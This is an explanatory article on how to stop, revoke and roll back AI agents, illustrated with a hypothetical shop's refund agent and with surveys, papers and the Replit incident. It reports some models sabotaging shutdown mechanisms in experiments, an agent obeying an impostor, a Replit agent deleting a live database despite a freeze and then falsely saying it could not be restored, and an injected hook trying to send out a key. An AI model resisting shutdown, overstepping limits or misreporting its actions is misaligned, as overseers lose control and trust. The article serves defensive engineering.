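In a small simulated test suite, Zhu and Wang scheduled an effect and then tried to prevent it. The effect still went through when they only cancelled the task or only withdrew the agent's authority at its source. They prevented it only when they also placed a block at the service responsible for carrying it out.

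### The steps of a shutdown

The shop could write its procedure like this:

1. Find every running copy of the agent, its sub-agents, its credentials and its scheduled jobs.
2. Block new actions at the gateway and the refund server, and send new tickets to employees.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials, and have the sign-on system refuse to issue more.
4. Stop the sub-agents, and pause any queue or scheduled job that acts for the agent.
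5. Ask the payment company about every refund that was in progress, and record each as completed, cancelled or unknown.
6. Save the logs, settings and stored memory before anyone deletes or restarts anything.

The first step is quick only if the shop already keeps an up-to-date list of its agents. Many companies don't, according to a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (April 2026). The same group's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (March 2026) put that share at 68%. Those organizations would find it hard to cut off an agent without also cutting off employees. If the list is out of date, the operator should block refunds at the refund server before searching for copies of the agent, because the block also covers copies nobody has found.

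Revoking credentials at the sign-on system may miss accounts that exist only inside an application. Orchid Security, which sells a kill switch for agents, says two-thirds of nonhuman accounts are of this kind (SC Media, *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform*, 2026). An organization can look for such accounts in its own systems, such as its order database and mail server. It also has to replace any fixed keys the agent might have copied, because they don't expire.

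Sub-agents are harder to stop when they also work for someone else. Suppose the email agent sends delivery notices for the warehouse as well as refund messages. Revoking everything below the coordinator would stop the delivery notices too. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing only the relevant handover of authority, not the whole account. An agent can then keep working if it has another valid source of authority but must stop once it has none, even if another company runs it. Zhu and Wang add that the shared agent must formally switch each remaining job to the other source. Otherwise it could finish sending the coordinator's refund messages under the warehouse's authority.

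*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking a credential blocks a retry but doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, or show whether the service completed it. If the payment company's records don't show whether it did, the log should list the request's outcome as "unknown" until someone finds out. Zhu and Wang apply the same rule to the whole shutdown, so a timeout never counts as proof that the agent has stopped.

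Saving evidence is the last step in the list, but the need to do it limits how operators can carry out every earlier step. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating suspect material and recording where it came from before deleting it. An operator who stops the agent by deleting its container may also delete the planted paragraph that caused the refunds.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

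A gateway can check a self-contained token's signature and expiry time without contacting the sign-on system. That check doesn't detect revocation, so a revoked token works until it expires. If the gateway instead looks up the token with the sign-on system at each use, the sign-on system can refuse the next call after revoking the token.

Suppose the support agent issues two refunds a minute overnight, using a token that covers all refunds. The worst case is that it renewed the token just before the decision to stop:

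refunds after the decision = refunds per minute × minutes left on the token

| Credential | Calculation | Most refunds after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained, 60 minutes | 2 × 60 | 120 |
| Self-contained, 5 minutes | 2 × 5 | 10 |
| Looked up, with the gateway reusing each answer for 30 seconds | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
| Valid for three refunds | Doesn't depend on speed | 3 |

These figures assume that revocation is the shop's only control. At $80 each, 120 refunds would cost $9,600, but the shop's $2,000 daily limit would stop the agent after 25 at most. A token tied to one ticket and one order would limit the loss further.

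*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) applies the same formula to much faster agents. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated an agent making 100 calls per time step. After revocation, the agent could make 6,000 more calls if its token stayed valid for the remaining 60 steps, 2,400 if the token was checked every 23 steps, 500 if the revocation was broadcast and took five steps to arrive, and 50 if the token was limited to 50 uses. Speeds and delays were fixed, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test a real system. Parakhin also notes that an attacker could use the calls remaining under a use limit for the most damaging actions.

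Short token lifetimes have drawbacks. An agent with five-minute tokens renews them 288 times a day, compared with 24 times for 60-minute tokens. If the sign-on system is down for 20 minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens stops working, while only about a third of those with 60-minute tokens need to renew in that time. A token can also expire halfway through a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who have to reauthorize agents too often tire of it and grant broad, lasting permissions.

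Live lookups add a network trip to each call. If the lookup service goes down, the gateway must immediately start refusing valid calls or risk accepting revoked tokens. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a version in which the service also checks each of a token's ancestors. The shop could then cut off the coordinator and everything below it at once, but each extra level adds delay.

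At two refunds a minute, the shop would hardly notice the delay from looking up the token each time, so it makes sense to do that for every refund. For reading orders, it makes sense to use short-lived, self-contained tokens, because a few minutes of extra access usually does less harm there.

### Broadcasting a revocation

A sign-on system can also announce a revocation instead of waiting for gateways to ask. Several standards and proposals cover parts of this:

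- OAuth token revocation lets a program ask the issuer to invalidate a particular token. The standard acknowledges that some servers may learn of this later than others.
- Global Token Revocation, a proposed extension, covers all of an account's tokens and allows an optional notice when the issuer has finished.
- The Shared Signals Framework defines how systems send each other security events, either by pushing them to a receiver or by letting the receiver collect them.
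- The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events themselves, such as "session revoked".

An agent may still have access after a revocation message is delivered. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system with eight gateways on Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source sign-on system, sent revocations to two receivers, and each receiver passed them on to four gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways.

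That receiver still acknowledged and stored the message, so the revocation appeared successful from Keycloak's side. But the receiver's four gateways allowed all the calls assigned to them, 112 of the 225 in the test, and every one changed a file or a database. The same thing happened in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of machines. When the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused every call.

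The share of calls that got through depended on how the researchers assigned calls to gateways, so it isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail in practice. Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when the operator has confirmation from every known gateway that it is enforcing the change, and separate records showing no further effects during a set period.

### How fast companies say they can stop an agent

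Three surveys from 2026 asked about this. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff that sells AI training and credentials, published *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026*. Okta, which sells identity products, published *Global CISO Insights 2026*. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted the third for Cequence Security, a security vendor, and SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* (2026) reports the results.

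| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology | How quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident | 56% didn't know, 32% within 60 minutes, 7% longer |
| Okta | 306 security executives in six countries | About revoking a rogue agent's access; exact wording not published | 26% within minutes, 55% within hours, 5% couldn't identify or stop one |
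| EMA for Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees | How they would detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action | 32.2% within minutes and automatically, nearly 55% in hours with manual steps, 8% at a scheduled review, 4% only after measurable impact |

The sample size in the last row comes from *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026). According to a TechInformed report on the same survey, 71% of respondents worked at organizations headquartered in North America.

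ISACA's 56% figure doesn't show that most organizations can't halt an AI system, because a privacy officer may not know what the operations team can do. The question also covers AI systems of every kind, including chatbots that take no actions.

The similar figures from Okta and EMA don't confirm each other, because EMA's question includes the time needed to notice the problem. It is also unclear whether Okta's 55% includes the 26% who need only minutes. Okta reports that half of the companies with "advanced" identity governance can revoke access within minutes, and presents this as a benefit of investing in governance. This result is close to circular, because respondents placed themselves in the "advanced" group by saying they already had "automated, real-time access controls".

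All three surveys record what people believe about their organizations. Few can have checked those beliefs, since only 12% of respondents in ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026) reported a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

### The argument over kill switches

In February, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a risk-management profile for AI agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile recommends automatic shutdown when an agent reaches data outside its scope or crosses a risk threshold, with manual shutdown as a last resort. It also recommends that organizations choose between partial and complete shutdown based on severity, and investigate the cause before reactivating the agent.

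Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* objects that the profile treats shutdown as ending a single entity, although an agent may already have given tasks and keys to sub-agents, and "[k]illing the parent does not recall the children." It proposes combining the stop with quarantine, rollback, and limits on messages between agents and on how fast they act. The paper is right about this problem, as the support agent's sub-agents show. It is less fair to the profile, which also recommends restricting particular capabilities and permissions, though somebody still has to apply those restrictions to each sub-agent.

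The Stanford piece also warns that an agent may work around a shutdown as it would any other obstacle to its goal. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. In a benchmark of more realistic situations, the rate of resistance was about 16%. Perez argues that an operator can still revoke a credential or cut a connection regardless of the model's output, as long as the agent can't change those controls.

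Agents can also obey an impostor. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. The shop should therefore send its stop command to the gateway and the sign-on system, which can verify the sender, and never through the chat.

Ev Kontsevoy, who runs the identity company Teleport, makes a different criticism in TechInformed. He argues that the real problem is that agents have too many privileges, and that a properly governed agent never receives a task that someone would need to stop. He cites PocketOS, where an agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. Nobody could have stopped it in time, but narrower permissions would have prevented the loss. Teleport sells such controls, but Kontsevoy's point about speed is sound.

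A stop is still necessary. Perez calls it a fail-safe, a mechanism for when the ordinary safeguards have failed. Suppose customers discover that a certain description of damage always gets a refund. Every refund is under $100, goes to the right customer and matches the right order, so the shop's rules allow it. Until someone writes a new rule, only a stop limits the loss. Narrow permissions also help, because they limit what the agent can do in the minutes before the stop takes effect.

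Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody had stopped the system. Where stopping it was possible in principle, the obstacle was usually a lack of technical means for agentic systems and a lack of legal authority for informational and economic harms. News reports often leave out how an incident ended, so the 80% may be too high.

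### Full stop, read-only mode or quarantine

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. Perez notes that the emergency button on an escalator can injure riders when someone presses it without cause. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a similar concern about agents whose termination would cause serious financial loss, which is a reason to limit what such an agent may do before shutting it down entirely. In the shop, an abrupt stop might leave a customer without a promised refund or replacement lamp.

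*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends graduated responses, from slowing or pausing an agent through isolation to termination. For the support agent, the main choices are:

| Response | What the agent can still do | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Read tickets and look up orders, but not issue refunds or send email | The refunds are wrong but nothing suggests an attack | It keeps reading customer data and any planted instructions |
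| Quarantine | Nothing outside its isolated environment; its memory stays intact | Someone may have taken over the agent, or the cause is unclear | Work stops, and the saved memory may contain customer data |
| Full stop | Nothing | The shop has saved the evidence, or waiting would cost more than losing it | Tasks end at an arbitrary point |

Read-only mode lets the agent keep answering simple questions, but the shop has to enforce it at the gateway, not in the prompt. Read-only mode is the wrong choice for a data leak. As Parakhin points out, revoking a credential doesn't remove what the agent has already read, so the shop also has to block every way of sending that data out.

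Quarantine is the safest first response when nobody knows the cause, and some platforms now offer it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA says its Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds when the agent tries to leave its boundary. This covers only agents running on such a system.

The choice also depends on how precisely the company can separate one activity from another. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez reports that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A shop that handles refunds and delivery questions under one agent identity has the same problem if it needs to stop only the refunds.

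### Running a shutdown drill

A drill tests all of this before an incident. The shop sets up a copy of the agent with a payment test account, a queue of fake tickets, a sub-agent, a scheduled job and freshly issued tokens. A supervisor then orders a stop at a time the operator doesn't know in advance. The useful result is the time to last effect, measured from the stop order to the last change in the payment company's records.

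An illustrative drill might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:20:00 | The supervisor orders the stop |
| 10:21:30 | The operator blocks the agent at the gateway, after three more refunds |
| 10:22:10 | The harness exits, and the monitoring page shows "stopped" |
| 10:24:00 | The sign-on system confirms the revocation |
| 11:00:00 | The refund server's hourly job retries an old payment, and the payment company accepts it |

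Judging by the monitoring page, the stop seems to have taken about two minutes, but the time to last effect is 40 minutes. The operator blocked the gateway but forgot the refund server behind it. The shop could fix this by making the hourly job check for a stop before each payment.

The team has to keep watching for longer than the longest token lifetime and the longest gap between scheduled jobs, or trigger the jobs by hand. It should also record how long the operator took to find the right people and permissions, since that may take longer than any technical step.

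A later drill can cut one gateway off from the revocation message, as Liu and colleagues did. If that gateway never confirms the block, the team should record the result as unknown, even if no refund appears. The drill should end with a decision about restarting. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy documents on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully covers when it may resume. The shop will have to write its own conditions for restarting, such as a known cause, new credentials and an answer from the payment company for every refund still marked unknown.

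## Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent doesn't repair anything it has already done. Vendors and researchers use the word "rollback" for three different kinds of repair:

- restoring the agent's own saved state, such as its conversation and its place in a workflow
- restoring data the agent changed, such as an order record in the shop's database
- repairing effects on other people and companies, such as a refund or an email

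LangGraph saves checkpoints of an agent's state. According to *MatOS* (2026), it uses them for recovery, for branching from an earlier state, and for memory that lasts across sessions. If an operator returns a customer support agent to a checkpoint from before a mistaken refund, the refund disappears from the text the model receives, but the customer still has the money, and the resumed agent may issue the refund again. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring an agent's memory does not undo an email, a booking or a change in an outside service.

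Few researchers have worked on the other two. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*POLAR* (2026) explains that researchers on automated planning call an action reversible if later actions can restore the state that preceded it. Changing an order's status is reversible if the shop has saved the old status. A completed refund is compensable, because the shop can charge the customer again, but both payments stay on the customer's statement. Sending an email is irreversible. A correction may help, but the customer has still read the first message.

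Whether an action is reversible depends on how the organization sets up the tool as well as on what the tool does. Deleting a file is irreversible if no copy exists, but reversible if the "delete" tool moves the file to a backup folder. An email that waits in a queue for ten minutes before it is sent can be canceled during that time.

Compensation needs its own permissions and can fail in its own ways, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses. The support agent may issue refunds but has no permission to charge a customer's card to reverse one. Designers disagree about whether such an agent should get that permission. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a rule that allows an action also allows its compensation if the reason for the action turns out to be false.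 *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorization for any compensation. Separate authorization suits the shop better, because an agent that can charge customers could do them more harm than one that can only issue refunds.

### A bad run of 200 actions

Suppose the shop has given the support agent a fifth tool, which edits order records. One night the agent misreads a carrier's code for "delivered" as "returned damaged". It changes the status of 120 orders, issues 50 refunds of $40 each, and emails 30 customers to confirm a return they never made. Each refund is below $100 and goes to the customer who placed the order, and together they total exactly the $2,000 daily limit, so the shop's rules allow all of them. An employee notices the mistake the next morning.

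By then, staff have edited 18 of the 120 records. If the shop restores the whole database to the previous evening, it gets back all 120 old statuses but loses those 18 edits and every order that customers placed overnight. It's safer to restore one record at a time, and only if nobody has changed it since. Suppose the database gives a record a new version number with every edit, and the agent's edit to order 4417 produced version 8:

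```sql
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'delivered', version = 9
WHERE id = 4417 AND version = 8;
```

If an employee has edited the record since, its version is no longer 8 and the command leaves it unchanged. The command restores 102 records and leaves 18 for an employee to handle. In 11 of these, staff changed only another field, such as the delivery address, so the employee can restore the status and keep the new address. In the other seven, staff changed the status itself, and someone has to find out which value is right.

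| Actions | Restored or cancelled | Needs compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 record edits | 113, including 11 by hand | None | Seven records that need a decision |
| 50 refunds | Six that the payment company hadn't yet completed | 44 new charges, of which 35 succeed | $360 from the nine that fail, and 35 customers with an unexpected charge |
| 30 emails | None | 30 corrections | 30 customers who read a false message |

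With these invented numbers, the shop can restore or cancel 119 of the 200 actions. The other 81 need a decision, a payment or an apology, so "we can roll it back" is a poor description of the shop's position.

### Snapshots and logs of reverse operations

A snapshot is a saved copy of some data at one moment. Restoring it replaces the current data with the copy. This works even if nobody knows what the agent changed, but it also discards the work others have done since the snapshot.

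A log of reverse operations is more selective. Before each change, software outside the model saves the old value and the operation that restores it. To undo a run, the software carries out those operations from newest to oldest. The order matters when the agent has changed the same record twice, because only the first entry holds the original value, so it must be applied last.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early form of undo for language-model agents in *GoEX*. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to review the action beforehand, so an agent should act first if a person can then undo the action. For actions that can't be undone, they proposed using permissions to limit the possible damage. GoEx looks up the reverse of each call in a table. If the table has no entry, a language model writes one, and GoEx records whether the reversal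 worked, so in principle the model can be wrong only once for each kind of call. One mistake may be acceptable for a Slack message but not for a payroll run. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves.

Even a simple reversal needs details of the original call. Patil and colleagues note that "delete a Slack message" isn't enough to reverse "send a Slack message", because the software also needs the number of messages to delete. For databases, GoEx can instead hold a transaction open until the user accepts or cancels it. This guarantees that cancelling undoes the change, but other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. The paper presents a design and doesn't measure how often the model's reversals work.

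### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for database jobs that take too long to run as one transaction. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits the job into smaller transactions and gives each one a compensating operation. The shop could arrange a replacement lamp like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a lamp in the warehouse | Release the lamp |
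| 2 | Refund the original delivery fee | Charge the fee again |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the booking |
| 4 | Email the customer | None |

If step 3 fails, the saga charges the fee again and then releases the lamp. The email comes last because no later step can undo it. The customer may still see a refund arrive and then disappear, because each step takes effect as soon as it runs. If the new charge fails, a person has to finish undoing the earlier steps.

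On the night the agent made its mistakes, no step failed. The payment company accepted every refund and the mail server accepted every email, so nothing would have triggered an ordinary saga's compensations. The shop can still run them the next morning, but by then staff and customers have acted on the false records.

Workflow software such as AWS Step Functions and Camunda already supports sagas. Sagas are harder to use with an agent because its model chooses the steps as it runs, so a developer can't write out the whole sequence beforehand. SagaLLM addresses this by using a language model to find the compensation for each action and the inputs that compensation needs. *RAC* objects that the model could invent the compensation or its inputs, and instead works from a log of what the agent did. *RAC* describes a rival system, but its objection is sound when a wrong compensation could charge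 the wrong customer.

### Holding changes until someone checks them

The shop would have had much less to repair if the refunds and emails had never gone out. Staging means keeping a change in a temporary area until a person or program accepts it.

Atomix can undo an agent's actions for selected tools. Mohammadi and colleagues use the example of an agent that books a holiday. The flight, hotel and car reservations go through immediately because they can be cancelled, though the hotel charges a fee. Atomix holds the confirmation email and reports to the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email. But if Atomix releases two irreversible actions and the second fails, it can't undo the first.

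Kairos's monitor stages file changes and network requests as they leave an unmodified agent's virtual machine. The operator's policy forbids some effects outright and releases those whose important values, such as a recipient's address, come from trusted sources. Kairos holds most of the rest. *Kairos* illustrates this with a coding agent that follows an online guide to setting up a project:

1. The guide tells the agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Honest guides do this too, so the policy can neither approve nor forbid it.
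2. Kairos writes the hook to a separate layer of files that only the agent can see.
3. The agent carries on and saves a version of the code, which runs the hook.
4. The hook tries to send the user's private key to an attacker, and the policy refuses the request.
5. A reviewer, which can be a person or a second language model, looks at what happened after the hook was installed and discards it. The user's real files never changed.

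Network requests are harder to hold. Kairos can delay a request that changes something and give the agent a placeholder reply, but if the agent needs real information back, someone has to decide whether to allow the request before it is sent. For example, Kairos could hold a refund while a support agent drafts an email, unless the email has to include the payment company's reference number.

The tests compared Kairos with an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, AgentDyn and AutoDojo, three sets of tasks that contain planted instructions. AgentDyn's tasks are more open-ended than AgentDojo's, and AutoDojo's attacker rewrites its instructions after failed attempts.

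| Test and agent model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | Fell from 47.0% to 2.7% | 82.7% unprotected, 85.1% with Kairos | Rose from 59.8% to 69.5% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | Fell from 37.8% to 1.7% | 53.3% unprotected, 51.7% with Kairos | Fell from 55.5% to 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | Fell from 52.4% to 8.8% | 66.7% unprotected, 65.3% with Kairos | Not reported |

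When the researchers refused every uncertain effect instead of holding it for review, the agent completed only 42.7% of AgentDojo's attack-free tasks, and attacks succeeded about as often as before. Holding and reviewing effects therefore preserved about half of the agent's useful work. The researchers switched off both at once, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

Agents completed fewer AgentDyn tasks when they had to continue on placeholders. Tasks with one held effect kept 90% of their completion rate, while tasks with two or more kept 62%. The reviewing model increased token use by 17.7% in normal runs and 33.6% under attack. The virtual machine added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request.

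These security results don't test the virtual machine, because the benchmarks simulate their tools in memory. The researchers passed the simulated calls to the monitor through an adapter that knew which tools were reversible, which gave the monitor more information than a real boundary does. They also ran each configuration only once.

Unlike a LangGraph checkpoint, Kairos can discard a file change but leaves the step that made it in the agent's conversation. Kairos therefore has to tell the agent that the change never took effect.

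Staging would have helped with the 200 mistaken actions only if someone had spotted the error in time. Each refund used the right order number and customer, so a check on where those values came from might well have let it through. A simpler rule, such as holding all overnight emails and refunds until a supervisor has looked at the totals, would probably have caught 50 false returns, but customers with honest claims would have had to wait until morning.

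### Tests of undo and recovery

The clearest evidence that undo helps an agent do its work comes from cloud maintenance. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair failing cloud services. Before each attempt at a repair, the system records the current state and gives it a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

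The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts toward the severity score. After at most 20 commands, the system compares the new score with the old one. If the score went from 12 up to 18 and then down to 9, the system keeps the repair. If it went from 15 to 30, an undo component goes back through the list of actions and returns the service to its state when the score was 15. The agents may not take an action that has no undo.

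Using GPT-4o on 13 simulated failures, Chen and colleagues compared three versions:

| Version | Failures repaired, out of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retrying without undo helped very little, presumably because each failed repair left the service in a worse state for the next. The test covered only thirteen problems, but the difference was large. The underlying guarantee would be hard to apply to the shop because it depends on only one agent changing the system at a time and on undo restoring the earlier state exactly. Cloud platforms often let software record a desired state and return to it, but an agent can't reset the payment company or the shop's customers this way.

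Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 retail customer-service tasks, with a deliberately extreme 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. With Atomix, the agent finished 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or unrepaired effects. On the same tasks, replaying from checkpoints reached 53%, which is not statistically distinguishable from Atomix's result. The six other methods tested, including a plain saga, reached only 0–7%.

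The two differ on irreversible effects. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that shouldn't have gone out and sent all 500 that should. This result depends on a developer labeling the email tool correctly, because Atomix will send each email immediately if the tool is labeled "reversible". The researchers also used their own versions of the other methods, not complete commercial systems.

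An undo log can also be inaccurate. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault in which the outside service made the change but its reply was lost. Across 2,880 pairs of runs on two small Llama models, the agents completed the task in 83.5% of normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time.

| Recovery method | Recovered after the lost reply |
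|---|---|
| Try again | 42.8% |
| Keep a local log of changes | 43.9% |
| Attach a key to each request so the service can recognize repeats | 53.5% |

The local log hardly helped because it recorded what the agent had asked for, not what the service had done. It also had no reverse operations and no permission to query the service. Sah and colleagues imposed these limits on a version of their own undo system, so the result isn't a fair measure of the full system. Request keys worked every time on the three tasks whose services supported them, but most of the other services ignored the keys. The shop therefore needs to check the payment company's records before reversing anything, because "undoing" a refund that never went through would charge a customer for nothing.

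### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent from Replit, a platform for creating and hosting software. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. But the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had write access. Lemkin's team hadn't realized that the app's test and live versions shared one database.

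Lemkin then asked whether Replit could restore the data. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had called a rollback impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." According to The Stack, Replit's documentation at the time already listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse. SaaStr says the agent had no access to that documentation. The agent had so given a plausible answer without checking it, and SaaStr nearly gave up on data it could restore.

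Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results. That explanation is also model output, no more reliable than the claim about the backups. Lemkin said in an interview for *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database, then apologized* (Nolan, 2025) that the lesson was to challenge the agent's account next time instead of relying on it.

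Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones, improved its restore feature, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

Replit's current documentation shows that the three meanings of rollback are still separate within one product. According to *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback restores the project's files and the agent's conversation but, by default, not the database. Users can choose to include the test database, but they have to restore the live one through a separate feature. Users can also preview an old checkpoint before changing anything. According to Neon, which supplies the database technology, the preview uses a branch of the database as it stood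 at that moment, created without copying all the data, and Replit loads the matching code and agent memory. Rolling back does not undo external actions, such as an email the app sent after the checkpoint.

Replit now says its agent can't modify the live database. However, when a user publishes the app, Replit makes the same structural changes to the live database that the agent made to the test database, including deleting columns and tables. An agent's mistake could still affect live data, but only after a person publishes the app.

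Lemkin's data was recoverable because it was in a database Replit controlled and Replit had kept earlier versions. If the agent had emailed all 1,206 executives, restoring an earlier version would have recovered the records but not recalled the emails.

### Why undo is hard to add later

The shop can't add a reverse operation to somebody else's service. Patil and colleagues point out that software's ability to undo an action depends on how much access it has. An administrator can restore a file system, but a Gmail user can only do what Gmail allows. The shop could add a "cancel refund" button to its dashboard, but the button would work only if the payment company accepts cancellations.

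Missing history is a problem even in the shop's own database. If the support agent has overwritten order records for a year without saving the old values, adding a log now will help the shop undo only future changes. A nightly backup may contain some earlier values, but not those that were written and then overwritten between two backups. If the agent shared an account with other software, the shop may not even know which edits to reverse.

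The longer a mistake stays in place, the more work depends on it. After the 120 false returns, the warehouse may count lamps that never came back as stock and sell one to a new customer. Correcting the order record would still leave that customer without a lamp. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that staff who find a bad record can list everything that followed from it. These links are hard to rebuild afterwards because the payment log may show a refund and its amount but not the status that led to it.

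Undoing an agent's work is harder when other agents have acted on it. If a second agent read the false statuses and reordered stock overnight, the shop has to reverse both agents' work in the right sequence. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* identifies such overlapping work as a particular difficulty, and says that current production systems fall furthest short of its design in rollback.

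## Adding the controls to an agent already in service

The shop can't recover order values that the support agent overwrote before anyone started saving them. Other controls also depend on information that only an earlier step produces, so a team adding controls to an agent in service has to choose carefully which ones to add first.

### The order of work

An illustrative schedule for the support agent might look like this:

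| Step | Weeks | What fails later if the shop skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the agents, their credentials and their owners | 1 | A forgotten copy keeps using the old payment key, so the rules don't cover it and a shutdown misses it |
| 2. Record what each agent does | 2–3, then permanently | Nobody can judge the would-be refusals in step 4 or find the old values in step 6 |
| 3. Give each agent its own identity | 4–5 | The shop can't cut off the agent without also stopping the accounting script that shares its key |
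| 4. Run the rules in observation mode, which logs refusals without carrying them out | 6–8 | On the first day of enforcement, the rules refuse honest customers and staff turn them off |
| 5. Enforce the rules | 9–10 | An operator who orders a stop has no checkpoint that can refuse the next refund |
| 6. Test stopping and undoing | 11 | The shop learns during an incident which effects it can't stop or reverse |

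The shop starts recording the agent's tool calls before giving it a new identity, because the identity takes weeks to arrange and the shop can't recover records it didn't keep in the meantime. The harness already handles each call, so a developer can make it record them almost immediately. The payment company's log will still show one shared key for the agent and the accounting script, but the harness's records show which tools and orders the agent uses, which helps the shop choose permissions for the new identity.

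The shop still needs a crude way to stop the agent in the meantime, so someone should know from the first day how to cancel the shared payment key.

For the first step, asking each team about its agents will find only the ones people remember. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) suggests comparing several sources, such as program code, running software and issued credentials. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which sells a control system for agents. A running program that holds a credential but appears in nobody's code needs attention at once, while an agent that appears in code but never runs isn't a problem. Monitoring software can provide another source, such as New Relic's tool for detecting programs that call a model provider, including ones a customer didn't know it had.

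### What a record must hold

Suppose a customer's bank asks in March about a refund from December. The shop has to show who started it, which agent issued it, what permission and arguments the agent used, what the policy check decided, and what the payment company did.

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a minimum of seven items for every action that changes something. Koch and Wellbrock derived the list from a review of 24 sources and illustrated it with an imaginary purchasing agent, but didn't test it on a running system. The table applies the list to the $80 lamp refund and shows which items have a standard field in OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data.

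| Item | Record of the lamp refund | Standard OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permission | Dana, through the support agent, may refund up to $80 on order 4417 | Agent's ID, name and version, but not Dana or the permission |
| Rule and decision | Refund rule, version 12: allowed | None |
| State before the action | Order and ticket both belong to c-201; $1,840 already refunded today | None |
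| Action and arguments | Issue a refund of $80 on order 4417 | Tool name; arguments only if the developer turns them on |
| Approval or exception | None needed | None |
| Reference to the outside effect | The payment company's refund number | None, though it may appear in the tool's result if the developer records results |
| Link to the rest of the run | An ID shared by the ticket, the model calls and the refund | Conversation ID and tool call ID |

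The fields come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which cover tool calls, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which cover whole runs. TinyFish notes in a commentary that these fields identify the software that ran but not who authorized it. This omission is reasonable for a format aimed mainly at debugging, and developers can add their own fields for the missing items.

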